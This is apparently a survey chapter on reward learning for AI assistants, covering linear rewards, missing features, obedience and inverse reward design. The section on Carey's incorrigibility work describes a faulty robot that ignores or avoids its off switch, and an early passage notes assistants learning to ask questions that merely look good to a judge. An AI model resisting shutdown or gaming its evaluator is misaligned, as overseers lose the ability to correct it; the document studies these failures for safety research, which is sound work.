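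Single-turn training uses an even shorter horizon than QMDP. In the drinks example, an assistant that counts only the immediate reward values asking at −0.2 and serving a drink at 0, so it never asks. If it thinks tea is slightly more likely, it serves tea. QMDP waits for information that never comes, whereas an assistant trained on single replies guesses, because its reply is scored before the user can answer. In practice, a judge may give a good question a high score in its own right, which can reduce the guessing, but then the assistant learns to ask questions that look good to the judge, whether or not the answers are useful. When the reward covers the whole conversation, a better final answer can make up for the penalty for asking.

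Training over a longer horizon depends more on the human model. In single-turn training, everything the user has said comes from a real person, but in multi-turn training each simulated message affects what comes next, so errors can build up. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages and the other with a role-playing language model that began from a real user's opening message. When the assistants talked to the more realistic simulator, both their scores fell as the conversation went on, and the second assistant's fell much faster. When they talked to the role-playing model, the gap between them stayed roughly constant, so a developer who tested only with that model would have missed the second assistant's faster decline.

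As a compromise, Suh and colleagues propose that future work start from the middle of a real conversation and simulate only a limited number of further turns. The assistant could then learn that asking a question helps a turn or two later, and the simulated user would have fewer turns in which to drift from how people behave.

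## Rewards that are linear in hand-chosen features

Small worlds and short horizons make planning easier. A reward that is a weighted sum of features makes inference easier:

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a)

Here φ(s, a) is a list of k numbers, called features, that describe what happens when the assistant takes action a in state s, such as how long a trip takes or how close a robot arm comes to a person. The reward parameters θ are the weights on the features.

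This formula assumes that each feature adds to the reward separately and in proportion to its size, and that a designer has already listed every feature that matters. The second assumption is more restrictive. In a finite world, a designer could give every combination of state and action its own feature, equal to 1 there and 0 everywhere else, and any reward would then be linear. A weighted sum rules out some rewards only when the list of features is shorter than that.

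### What a weighted sum buys

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a park for its owner. Her reward falls by 1 for each minute the trip takes and by w for each lawn the robot drives over. The robot doesn't know w. The features are the number of minutes and the number of lawns, and their weights are −1 and −w.

| Path | Minutes | Lawns | Reward | If w = 1 | If w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | −4 − 2w | −6 | −10 |
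| B | 7 | 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

The robot assigns equal probability to w = 1 and w = 3. The expected reward of path A is then −8, which is also its reward at the mean, w = 2. The two are always equal for linear rewards, because E[θ · φ] = E[θ] · φ. A robot that has nothing more to learn can therefore plan as if the mean weights were the true ones, and here it takes path B. If the reward were not linear in θ, the expected reward would not usually match the reward for any single θ.

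Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this result for an assistant that first watches a person and then acts alone. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) for a robot that receives an order each round and decides whether to follow it. The rounds don't affect each other, and the optimal robot always takes the action that is best for the mean of its belief. The shortcut of acting on the mean fails when the robot can still ask questions.

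Linearity also lets a planner summarise a policy by its expected feature totals. If the robot takes path A on half its trips and path B on the other half, it averages 5.5 minutes and one lawn per trip, so the policy is worth −5.5 − w. The planner can compute the totals once and rescore the policy each time its estimate of w changes. Two policies with the same totals are equally good for every θ, so a robot that matches a demonstrator's totals does as well as she did, even without learning her weights.

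The third benefit is that the weights are easy to fit. If a Boltzmann-rational person makes a one-step choice, the log-probability that she picks a is

log P(a | θ) = βθ · φ(a) − log Σ exp(βθ · φ(a′))

where the sum is over all her options a′. The first term is linear in θ. The second is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is convex, and subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function. Adding up the log-probabilities of many choices keeps the total concave, so it has no false peaks, and a simple hill-climbing method will find the best weights if they exist.

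With β = 1, the robot's owner picks path A with probability 1/(1 + e^(2w−3)), which is 0.73 if w = 1 and 0.05 if w = 3. If she picks A once, the robot's belief that w = 1 rises from 50% to 94%. Its mean estimate of w falls to 1.12, the expected reward of A rises to −6.24, and the robot now prefers A. If the robot had no prior and saw her pick A seven times out of ten, the log-likelihood would have a single peak at w = 1.08, where the predicted probability of A is 70%. If she picked A all ten times, there would be no peak, because lowering w would always improve the fit slightly. Milli and colleagues find the same problem after a single order and solve it by limiting the size of θ.

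In longer tasks, the log-likelihood may not be concave. The value of a first step is the value of the best plan that starts with it. This value is the maximum of several linear functions, which is convex, so the first term of the log-likelihood is no longer linear. The MaxEnt model of drivers avoids this problem when transitions are deterministic, because it assigns probabilities to whole routes and the total reward of a route is linear in θ.

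Designers still use linear rewards for these reasons. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) calls them standard in preference-based RLHF. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use linearity to keep the number of questions small. Each comparison splits the space of possible weights with a flat boundary. In the park, for example, preferring A to B means w is below 1.5. Their method chooses comparisons that cut the remaining space roughly in half, so the number of questions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But it treats every answer as correct, so if the owner picked A by mistake when w was 3, the method would permanently rule out the true value.

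Shi and Knox also offer a procedure for choosing the features. The designer lists objectives such as avoiding traffic and avoiding construction, asks why each one matters, and replaces them with a more basic objective, here saving time. She then picks a measurable quantity to represent it, such as the trip's duration in seconds. The procedure makes the choice more systematic, but the designer must still think of everything that matters.

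### The features that early systems used

In their 2016 experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated person steer a robot around a grid while the robot learned which areas she valued. There were either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a fixed point whose location both players knew. Because the reward was linear in these features, it was practical to compute demonstrations that teach the robot their weights. The person chose a path that scored well and had feature totals close to those of the best policy for her true weights. Across 500 random sets of weights, the robot did better after these demonstrations than after ones that simply maximised her reward. On two of the three measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features, which the researchers take as a sign that fewer weights are easier to teach.

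Milli and colleagues described each of ten possible actions with ten random numbers. These features had no meaning, so the main experiments tested how well a robot learns weights, not whether a designer could name the right features. (When the robot's model lacked some of the features, it obeyed less than it should have.)

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used features with a meaning. A designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and forgets that it might meet lava. The robot treats her reward as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so it stays unsure about the weight on lava and plans for the worst case. In the simplest version, each terrain type, including lava, has its own feature. In another, the features are six readings from two sensors that agree until lava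 appears.

The hardest version gives the robot only 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depend on the terrain. The designer either fits a weighted sum directly to these numbers or trains a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target, and then puts weights on its output. The robot avoided lava about as well as in the simpler versions when the designer used the raw numbers, but did much worse with the classifier. The classifier had no category for lava, so it labelled each lava square as dirt, grass or the target, which removed the information the robot needed to avoid it.

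The same paper names linear rewards as a key limitation and gives the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue values. If the reward is a weighted sum of these values, a colour halfway between red and green gets the average of their rewards. If dirt were that colour, no weights could make the robot prefer it to both green grass and red lava.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) shows that a feature list can be too short without the robot detecting it. The robot asks a simulated designer to choose between candidate reward functions, or to set the weights on a few features while the others stay fixed. In one test, the robot picks from 100 flights, each with 20 features that stand for things like price and number of stops. In the other, the features are the distances to 20 objects on a grid.

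In one experiment, the designer's true reward also depended on products of features, which added hundreds of terms. One robot assumed the reward was linear in the original 20 features, became confident about the weights, and then performed badly in new environments. Another robot allowed for the products and did well, even though it still asked only about simple linear rewards. A reward with products is still a weighted sum if each product counts as a feature, so the first robot failed because its feature list left them out. Because it was confident, it would also have had little reason to ask for help.

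### Testing the two halves on real drivers

All of these experiments used simulated people. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* tests the two assumptions separately on real trips. The hand-chosen features describe stretches of road and include predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type. Using the same model of how drivers plan, the paper compares four kinds of reward:

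| Reward model | Parameters worldwide | Car trips matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One weight per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus one weight per segment | 360 million | 50.3% |

The neural network drops the weighted sum but keeps the designers' features, and it gains 0.7 percentage points. The model with one weight per segment gains 3.7 points. It is still linear, because each segment is a feature, but it can capture aspects of a road's value that the designers' features leave out. Adding the neural network to this model gains another point. Most of the improvement therefore came from no longer relying on hand-chosen features, and little from dropping linearity. The results for mopeds and scooters follow the same pattern, at 49.4%, 50.0%, 54.1% and 55.6%.

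The comparison has some weaknesses. The neural network was small, with two hidden layers of 18 units, so a larger one might have gained more. The accuracy figures come from nine metropolitan areas, while the parameter counts are for the whole world. All four models also started from Google's hand-tuned penalties, which matched 42.7% of trips on their own, so the segment weights corrected a reward that people had designed rather than replacing it.

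Some of those corrections did not reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, and the model learned a large positive weight that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open when posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative weight. These cases came from an inspection of the largest weights in each region, so some of the strongest apparent preferences in the model were compensating for map errors. If someone later fixed the map but kept the weights, the positive weight in Nottingham would start sending drivers down that road for no reason.

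The segment model also estimated route probabilities poorly. Its average negative log-likelihood on real trips was 26.7, compared with 3.9 for the plain weighted sum (lower is better). Combining the segment weights with the neural network reduced this to 2.9. A navigation app only needs the best route, but an assistant that updates a belief by Bayes' rule relies on these probabilities.

The segment model also needs far more data than one person can provide. It learned from 110 million trips of about 100 segments each, or roughly 30 segment crossings per weight. Each of its weights applies to only one segment, whereas a weight on travel time applies to all of them. A household robot that sees a few dozen choices can't learn a separate weight for every situation, so it needs a short list of features from some other source.

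### Learning the features instead

A robot can learn from many people in advance and then adjust a small linear model to the person it is helping. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) tests this on tidying. A simulated person hands over an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person corrects any mistake. The reward has one weight for each pairing of object and location, or 625 weights in the largest version. A transformer neural network generates starting values for all the weights from the person's recent behaviour, and a simple linear rule updates them after each correction.

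In the largest version, the transformer placed 41.2% of objects correctly when it proposed linear weights and 16.0% when it predicted placements directly. Updating the weights took about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for updating the transformer, and accuracy over time was similar. But Newman and colleagues generated their simulated people from a linear model of the same form, so the experiment favoured the linear approach and doesn't show that real people's preferences about cupboards are linear.

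*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps the designer's features but learns how circumstances change them. For example, distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and hardly at all when it is off. For each feature, the robot shows the person two situations and asks in which one it respects that feature better. A small neural network learns from the answers to rescale the feature, and the final reward is a weighted sum of the rescaled features. In simulation, after 100 to 300 questions about the features, the robot could learn a new reward with about a tenth as many comparisons as methods that learned everything together.

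Twelve people also taught the robot their own preferences. They rated the rescaled features as closer to what they wanted than the originals, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 questions per feature. Six broadly agreed on how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, while the other six had five different views. A designer who had fixed this relationship in advance would have satisfied about half of them.

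Even when the features are right, a person's behaviour may not show how much each one matters to her. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee. She keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. Either she doesn't care about the laptop or she is too busy with the cup to think about it. In the paper's model, each feature has its own β for how carefully she attends to it. Her behaviour depends only on the product of β and the feature's weight, so if β is zero, every weight fits her behaviour equally well.

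The robot looks for features that vary more across a person's demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a user study, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after just watching the robot.

The follow-up by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two movements. The robot starts with what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the ones she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It focuses its questions on the neglected features and explains that she should pay attention to them when she answers. In simulation, this beat standard comparison learning by up to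 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the starting belief and the explanations each helped the robot recover the person's reward, and using both helped more.

This is some of the best evidence that an assistant can seek the information it lacks, but the robot can only ask about features on its list, and a language model judges which of those are irrelevant. If the model wrongly dismissed a feature, the robot would start with a weight near zero for it, leave it out of its explanation and assume that the user's answers contained no information about it, so it would have no way to discover the mistake.

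### When nobody can read the features

Reward models for language models usually learn their own features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the typical design, a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. The score is usually a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, so the reward is still linear in those activations, but they are learned features without names.

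A robot with unnamed features could still pick informative comparisons, but it couldn't tell the person to watch the distance to the laptop. A designer would also find it harder to fix a mistake. If a flight-booking assistant has a named feature for overnight flights, she can correct how it treats them by changing one weight. *RDA* (2026), a paper on designing rewards for reinforcement learning, describes learned reward models as "hard to correct once misaligned".

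Features can be readable without being hand-chosen. Nobody at Google selected 360 million road segments as meaningful properties, but each weight belongs to a place on a map. Someone could look up the largest weights, find the gate in Nottingham and see that its weight didn't reflect a preference. In a neural reward model, a similar mistake would be spread across many activations that don't correspond to anything a person can look up.

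Researchers have tried to recover readable features with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features drawn from a much larger set. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* builds one into the reward model, so a designer can trace each score to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) applies one to a trained reward model, picks out features related to safety, and tests them by corrupting or cleaning the preference data. Both make a reward model easier to inspect, but people or other models have to label the features afterwards, and a label may not cover everything a feature responds to.

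Learned features also complicate the assistant's belief about the reward. Mindermann and colleagues note that they can average their reward functions only because the functions all use the same features. They suggest that neural networks could meet this condition by sharing every layer except the last. The assistant could then be unsure how much each feature matters, but it would still treat the features as certain, as it does when a designer chooses them.

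## When the true reward is missing from the assistant's hypotheses

An assistant that treats its feature list as complete gives zero probability to every reward that depends on anything else. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood, so those probabilities stay at zero whatever the assistant observes. Observing a person therefore corrects the assistant only if her true reward, or another reward that recommends the same actions, had a positive probability at the start. (If the possible rewards form a continuous range, the prior has to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the true one.) Milli and colleagues rely on this condition when they show that the mean of a robot's belief converges to the true reward as evidence accumulates. Without it, more evidence can make the assistant more certain of a false reward.

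### How a belief becomes confident and wrong

The delivery robot in the park is again choosing between the short path A across two lawns and the longer path B around them. It still assigns equal probability to the penalty w for each lawn being 1 or 3. Suppose w is really 3, but path B also passes a dog run. She would give up 6 to keep the robot away from dogs, but the robot has no feature for them.

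| Path | Her true reward | Robot's value if w = 1 | Robot's value if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −6 | −10 |
| B | −13 | −7 | −7 |

With β = 1, she chooses path A 95% of the time. The robot expects her to choose it 73% of the time if w = 1 and 5% of the time if w = 3, so each time she does, the odds in favour of w = 1 grow by a factor of about 15. After ten such choices, the odds are about 760 billion to one.

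The robot then moves to another park, where the paths have the same lengths and lawns but there are no dogs. It takes path A, which is worth −10 to her, but path B is worth −7. If she starts choosing path B, each choice shifts the odds back by a factor of only 3.5, and the robot has to see 21 such choices before it changes its route.

The robot applied Bayes' rule correctly. The rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so the belief concentrates on whichever one predicts her choices best, even if it predicts them poorly. The error would have been harmless if every lawn-free path had passed a dog run, because the robot would then have recommended the right path every time using w = 1.

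### Missing features and extra features

Milli and colleagues measured how such errors affect obedience in a supervision POMDP, their model of a robot that can follow or refuse orders. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows the order. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it earns on average than a robot that always obeys. If the robot's model is correct, the best policy's advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the person makes mistakes, because a robot that always obeys repeats all of them.

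In the simulations, each of ten actions has ten random features, the true weights are also random, and the person's β is 0.5. The robot acts on the weights that make the person's past orders most probable. Milli and colleagues then gave the robot too many features or too few.

When the robot's list of features included irrelevant ones, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list. It still earned more than a blindly obedient robot, and in the long run it reached the maximum possible advantage, because the true reward was still among its hypotheses, with weights of zero on the extra features. When the list was missing features, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot.

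This kind of robot carries out an order only if some set of weights makes that order the best action. Suppose a robot's only feature is speed, and its owner can order it to drive slowly, at a medium pace or fast. If the weight on speed is positive, fast is best, and if it is negative, slow is best. No weight makes the medium pace best, so the robot will never choose it, however often she orders it. Adding a feature for noise could make the medium pace best under some weights. With ten actions and one feature, the robot will never carry out at least eight of the ten possible orders, but with nine or more random features per action, every order is best under some set of weights.

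Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a compatible result in a different setting, where one agent infers another's reward to influence it. The method still outperformed its no-influence baseline after two or five features with true weights of zero were added. But both results come from simulations, and in Milli and colleagues' case the features were also statistically independent and the robot could see as many orders as it needed. A household robot has to identify the irrelevant features from far less evidence.

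### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect that its list is too short. For the first ten orders, the robot obeys. Then, for each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether those weights recommend it. With the right features, they almost always should. If too many orders fail the check, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In simulation, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

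The test depends on how the robot estimates the reward. A robot that fits its weights to a single order, with no prior, will follow that order if any weights favor it. A Bayesian robot's prior might lead it to reject an order that its features could explain, so a rejection would not clearly indicate a missing feature.

The test detects orders that the robot can't explain at all, but it misses orders that the robot explains wrongly, as the delivery robot did. In these simulations, a robot with nine of the ten true features would pass practically every time, because nine random numbers per action are enough to make any of ten actions look best under some weights. That robot could still be wrong about what the person wants.

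### A wrong sign and an ignored off switch

A mistake in the formula that turns a parameter into a reward can leave out the true reward, just as a missing feature can. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a robot with such a mistake, even though it has the right parameter and the right prior over it.

The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1, while a safe plan is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips the sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ and believes that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Because it doesn't know that its formula could be wrong, it chooses the risky plan whatever the human orders. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ = 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, nothing she does can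 make the average positive.

Carey then adds an off switch that the human can use partway through the risky plan. Shutting down is worth 0, but the faulty robot ignores the order because continuing is worth either 2 or 54 under its hypotheses. The true value, −50, is not among them, so the robot attributes the order to human error. The off-switch theorem excludes this case by requiring the robot's hypotheses to include the true reward.

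Carey tries several repairs. The table shows the best average result the human can achieve with each:

| Design | Behaviour of the faulty robot | Human's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Programmers hard-code obedience to the switch | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the switch | Avoids it | Negative |
| Hard-coded, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | 0 |
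| Hard-coded, with the same reward for shutting down as for continuing | Depends on whether avoiding the switch costs or earns a little | Positive or negative |

The last row is a simple version of *utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making a machine neither seek nor resist shutdown. It works if bypassing the switch leaves the robot worse off. But if the robot can gain even slightly from bypassing it, for example by reusing the switch's parts, it will do so and the loss returns.

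Carey chose these payoffs and error rates to make a point, so the games can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail like this. But they show that one wrong symbol in the code can remove the incentive to accept correction, even though correction was supposed to guard against such errors.

### Can designers widen the prior?

An obvious reply is to make the robot unsure about the sign as well, and in this example it needs very little doubt. Suppose the faulty robot expects one order in 200 to be a mistake. Considering only the shutdown order, it would obey if it gave the flipped sign a probability of more than about 0.6%. The possible loss of 50 is so large that once the robot includes it among its hypotheses, the order becomes strong evidence that something is wrong.

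This works for an error that the designer has thought of. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar failures. Carey also notes that a robot uncertain about everything that might matter would have to reason over all possible worlds and values, which is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain their own mistakes.

In another of Carey's examples, a robot's software treats two different actions, one better and one worse, as the same action. The human always orders the better one. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, so it passes Milli and colleagues' test, but it always performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will never shut down. More uncertainty about her reward wouldn't help, since the robot can't represent the difference between what she ordered and what it did.

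Carey suggests a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. The robot should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it, even if its reward, prior or list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL but doesn't provide one. The last three rows of the table show why building one is difficult.

### Inverse reward design

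*Inverse reward design*, the method used for the robot that had to avoid lava, deals with a more ordinary mistake, in which the designer's reward leaves out something she didn't foresee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for how much can be inferred about the true reward from the one she stated.

Let θ be the true weights and θ̃ the weights she wrote down. Let φ(θ̃) be the average feature totals of a robot that follows θ̃ in the training environment. The likelihood is

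P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp( β θ · φ(θ̃) )

The designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standards, and β measures how reliably she does this. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief:

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) exp( β θ · φ(θ̃) ) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) sums exp(β θ · φ(θ′)) over every reward θ′ she could have written. Without this correction, the belief would favour weights that score all behaviour highly, instead of weights that score the behaviour she chose above the alternatives.

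Now suppose that one of the features counts lava squares and the training map has no lava. The lava count is then zero for every possible θ′, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(θ), and it drops out of the formula. The robot's belief about that weight therefore stays the same as its prior, even if the designer wrote a weight of zero for lava.

Z(θ) is hard to compute because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One sums the terms for a random sample of rewards. The other treats the stated reward as β demonstrations with feature totals φ(θ̃) and runs ordinary IRL on them.

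### Planning for the worst case

A robot that is unsure about lava may still walk through it. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot can take a four-step route that crosses one lava square or an eight-step route that avoids it. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. Their mean is zero, so the short route has an expected reward of −4 and the long one −8, and a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route through the lava.

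Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a different planner. It draws a sample of weights from the belief, scores every step by the worst reward that any of them gives, and picks the route with the highest total:

maximise Σ min θᵢ · φ(s_t), with the sum over steps t and the minimum over sampled weights θᵢ

The short route now scores −14, so the robot goes around. Applying a single worst-case θᵢ to the whole route was less reliable, because one sample then had to assign low reward to every type of terrain at once.

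Worst-case planning also has to measure rewards relative to a reference point. Adding the same constant to every option's features never changes which option has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the designer shifts the features so that one option has all zeros, its reward is zero under every θ, and the robot will pick it unless another option is better under every θ. Using the starting position as the reference point makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average feature totals from training worked best in these experiments, possibly because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

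An assistance game doesn't by itself make the robot avoid unfamiliar terrain without asking anyone, so a designer who wants that behavior has to add it as a separate rule.

### Lavaland with and without a lava feature

The training maps in Lavaland, the grid used to test the method, were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched it. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain type, it often entered lava if it took the stated reward literally, but reliably avoided lava if it used inverse reward design.

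In the version without a lava feature, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square. The designer took 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares and fitted weights that gave rewards of about 0.1, −0.2 and 1. Because the examples covered only three terrains, many other sets of weights would have led to the same behaviour in training but given very different rewards for lava. The robot considered those weights too, and it avoided lava because some of them gave lava a very low reward.

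The method thus recovers from an omission in the stated reward only if the true reward is among the hypotheses. The 50 numbers for lava differed enough from those for dirt and grass that some weights could penalise lava without penalising the other two. Sorting the squares with a classifier first removed most of that difference, so the robot did much worse in that version.

Inverse reward design also assumes that the robot knows which environment the designer had in mind, and that her mistakes are random. If she systematically undervalues something in the training environment, the robot will mistake that for her preference. The worst-case planner also avoids anything unfamiliar, even things she would have liked, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to fixing this.

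### Asking about what training left open

Mindermann and colleagues developed such questions. In their flight-booking example, a designer penalises price and stops but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The assistant still picks the right flight in training, a direct one for $7. With inverse reward design, it learns only that the $7 flight was best, not how she would compare worse options. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. With the first, the assistant would book an $8 daytime flight, and with the second, a $6 overnight flight. If she picks the first, the assistant learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

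These comparisons are more informative because they cover choices that an agent with a good reward function would never make in training. In simulation, after as few as five questions, asking about small, randomly chosen sets of options led to better performance in new environments than the full method did. But the questions all concern one training environment, so if it has no overnight flights, the answers can't show how much she dislikes them.

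In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot continues to ask questions after deployment. It collects the environments it encounters into batches, asks about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In one experiment, new features appeared with every batch, and the robot reached the best possible performance after about 40 belief updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. The simulated person always knew the true reward and had to answer each question separately for every environment in the batch.

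The robot's list of features in this experiment included the new ones from the beginning, each with a value of zero until it appeared. The robot therefore already had a weight for each new feature and only needed evidence about it, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the robot encountered something its list couldn't describe. With the cautious planner, the robot also sometimes ignored its goal and stayed where its uncertainty about the reward was low, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success".

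### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot checks whether any of its hypotheses is good enough by learning β along with θ. If some θ explains the person's behaviour well, the robot assigns more probability to that θ with a high β. If she is pursuing something outside the hypothesis space, her behaviour looks random under every θ, and the robot assigns more probability to low values of β. The robot has to keep the length of θ fixed, because doubling every weight has the same effect on its predictions as doubling β.

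In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When participants tried to protect the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. The robot had no feature for distance from a person's body, and when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves, it correctly had low confidence in all its hypotheses.

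The method failed when a known feature happened to match the missing one. From a different starting position, some movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. The dog run has the same effect in the park. As long as the owner keeps choosing path A, w = 1 explains her behaviour very well, and a robot that learns β becomes more confident. It would notice a problem only after seeing her choose path A in one park and path B in the other. The features are identical in both parks, so neither w = 1 nor w = 3 fits unless β is close to zero.

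The opposite error is possible too. People asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. So their demonstrations looked noisy even though the feature was on the list, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the feature clearly.

Bobu and colleagues then tested how a robot should use this information when people push on its arm to correct it. One robot learned fully from every push, while the other learned less from pushes it couldn't explain. When people corrected something that neither robot had a feature for, the second robot ended up significantly closer to the desired movement, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robots did have the feature, there was no significant difference. The second robot still didn't learn what people wanted when the feature was missing; it only avoided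 drawing false conclusions about other things.

Low confidence can therefore lead to opposite behaviour in different designs. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys when it can't explain its orders, while Bobu and colleagues' robot largely disregards corrections it can't explain. Bobu and colleagues also list stopping to ask for clarification as an option. Disregarding a push is fairly safe while the person has a hand on the robot's arm and can push again. But an assistant that disregarded a shutdown order it couldn't explain would be ignoring the order exactly when its model of the person was wrong.

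### Adding hypotheses in words

A robot that notices a gap still needs a way to fill it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a language model to edit the list of features when a person objects to what the robot is doing. If she says not to spill coffee on her laptop, the language model makes up to three kinds of edit:

1. If no existing feature covers her objection, it adds one and writes the code to measure it. Here that is the distance to the laptop.
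2. It looks for a broader purpose behind the objection and widens existing features to match, so the distance to the laptop becomes the distance to any electronic device.
3. It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The paper tested this on grid maps, including a version of Lavaland with a swamp as well as lava. A score of 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the worst:

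| Method | Feature missing | Feature too narrow | Irrelevant feature | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Starts with a long list and removes features | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model for a new list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In a second test with a simulated robot arm, the other methods got worse over a series of five corrections, partly because they accumulated irrelevant features. This qualifies Milli and colleagues' advice to include too many features. Extra features are nearly harmless when the robot has plenty of evidence, but they can mislead a robot that learns from a few demonstrations.

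FLEX relies on the person to detect the problem. She has to see the robot do something wrong, recognise why and be able to say so, which is too late if the first mistake is serious. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense. Twelve users in a study rated it highest on all five measures, though not every difference was significant. But the researchers had told them which preferences to teach, and these were widely shared ones such as keeping coffee away from electronics. According to the paper, the approach will probably fail for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the language model removes a feature the person cares about, the robot again assigns her true reward zero probability until she complains.

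*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) changes the definition of the assistance game by replacing the fixed θ with a set of plain-language goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. Someone planning a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients" and later add that it has to serve 12 people and contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

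Their assistant uses a language model to propose sets of goals, drop unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. The more likely set in each pair gets two wins, and the other gets two losses. If both seem likely, each gets one win, and if both seem unlikely, each gets one loss. A set's share of wins is a rough measure of its probability. Unlike ordinary Bayesian probabilities, these shares don't have to add up to 1, so every candidate can score badly at once. The assistant also sees which sets scored too low to act on and can choose to talk to the user about them.

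In shopping, household and coding tasks, this assistant matched users' intentions better than ones that didn't track goals explicitly. Language models judged the results, with some checks by people. Because the set of goals is open-ended, the guarantee that this section began with no longer holds. A goal that is missing at the start can be added later, but the language model may never propose the right one, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method converges.

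### Reward models for language models

A neural reward model can represent far more rewards than a short list of features, so the true reward is less likely to be missing. But many rewards will fit the same human judgements, and training may settle on one that tracks something correlated with quality, such as length. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more expressive hypothesis space also makes errors harder to notice, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single piece of behaviour. The robot then needs a lot of varied input before every hypothesis fails to explain it.

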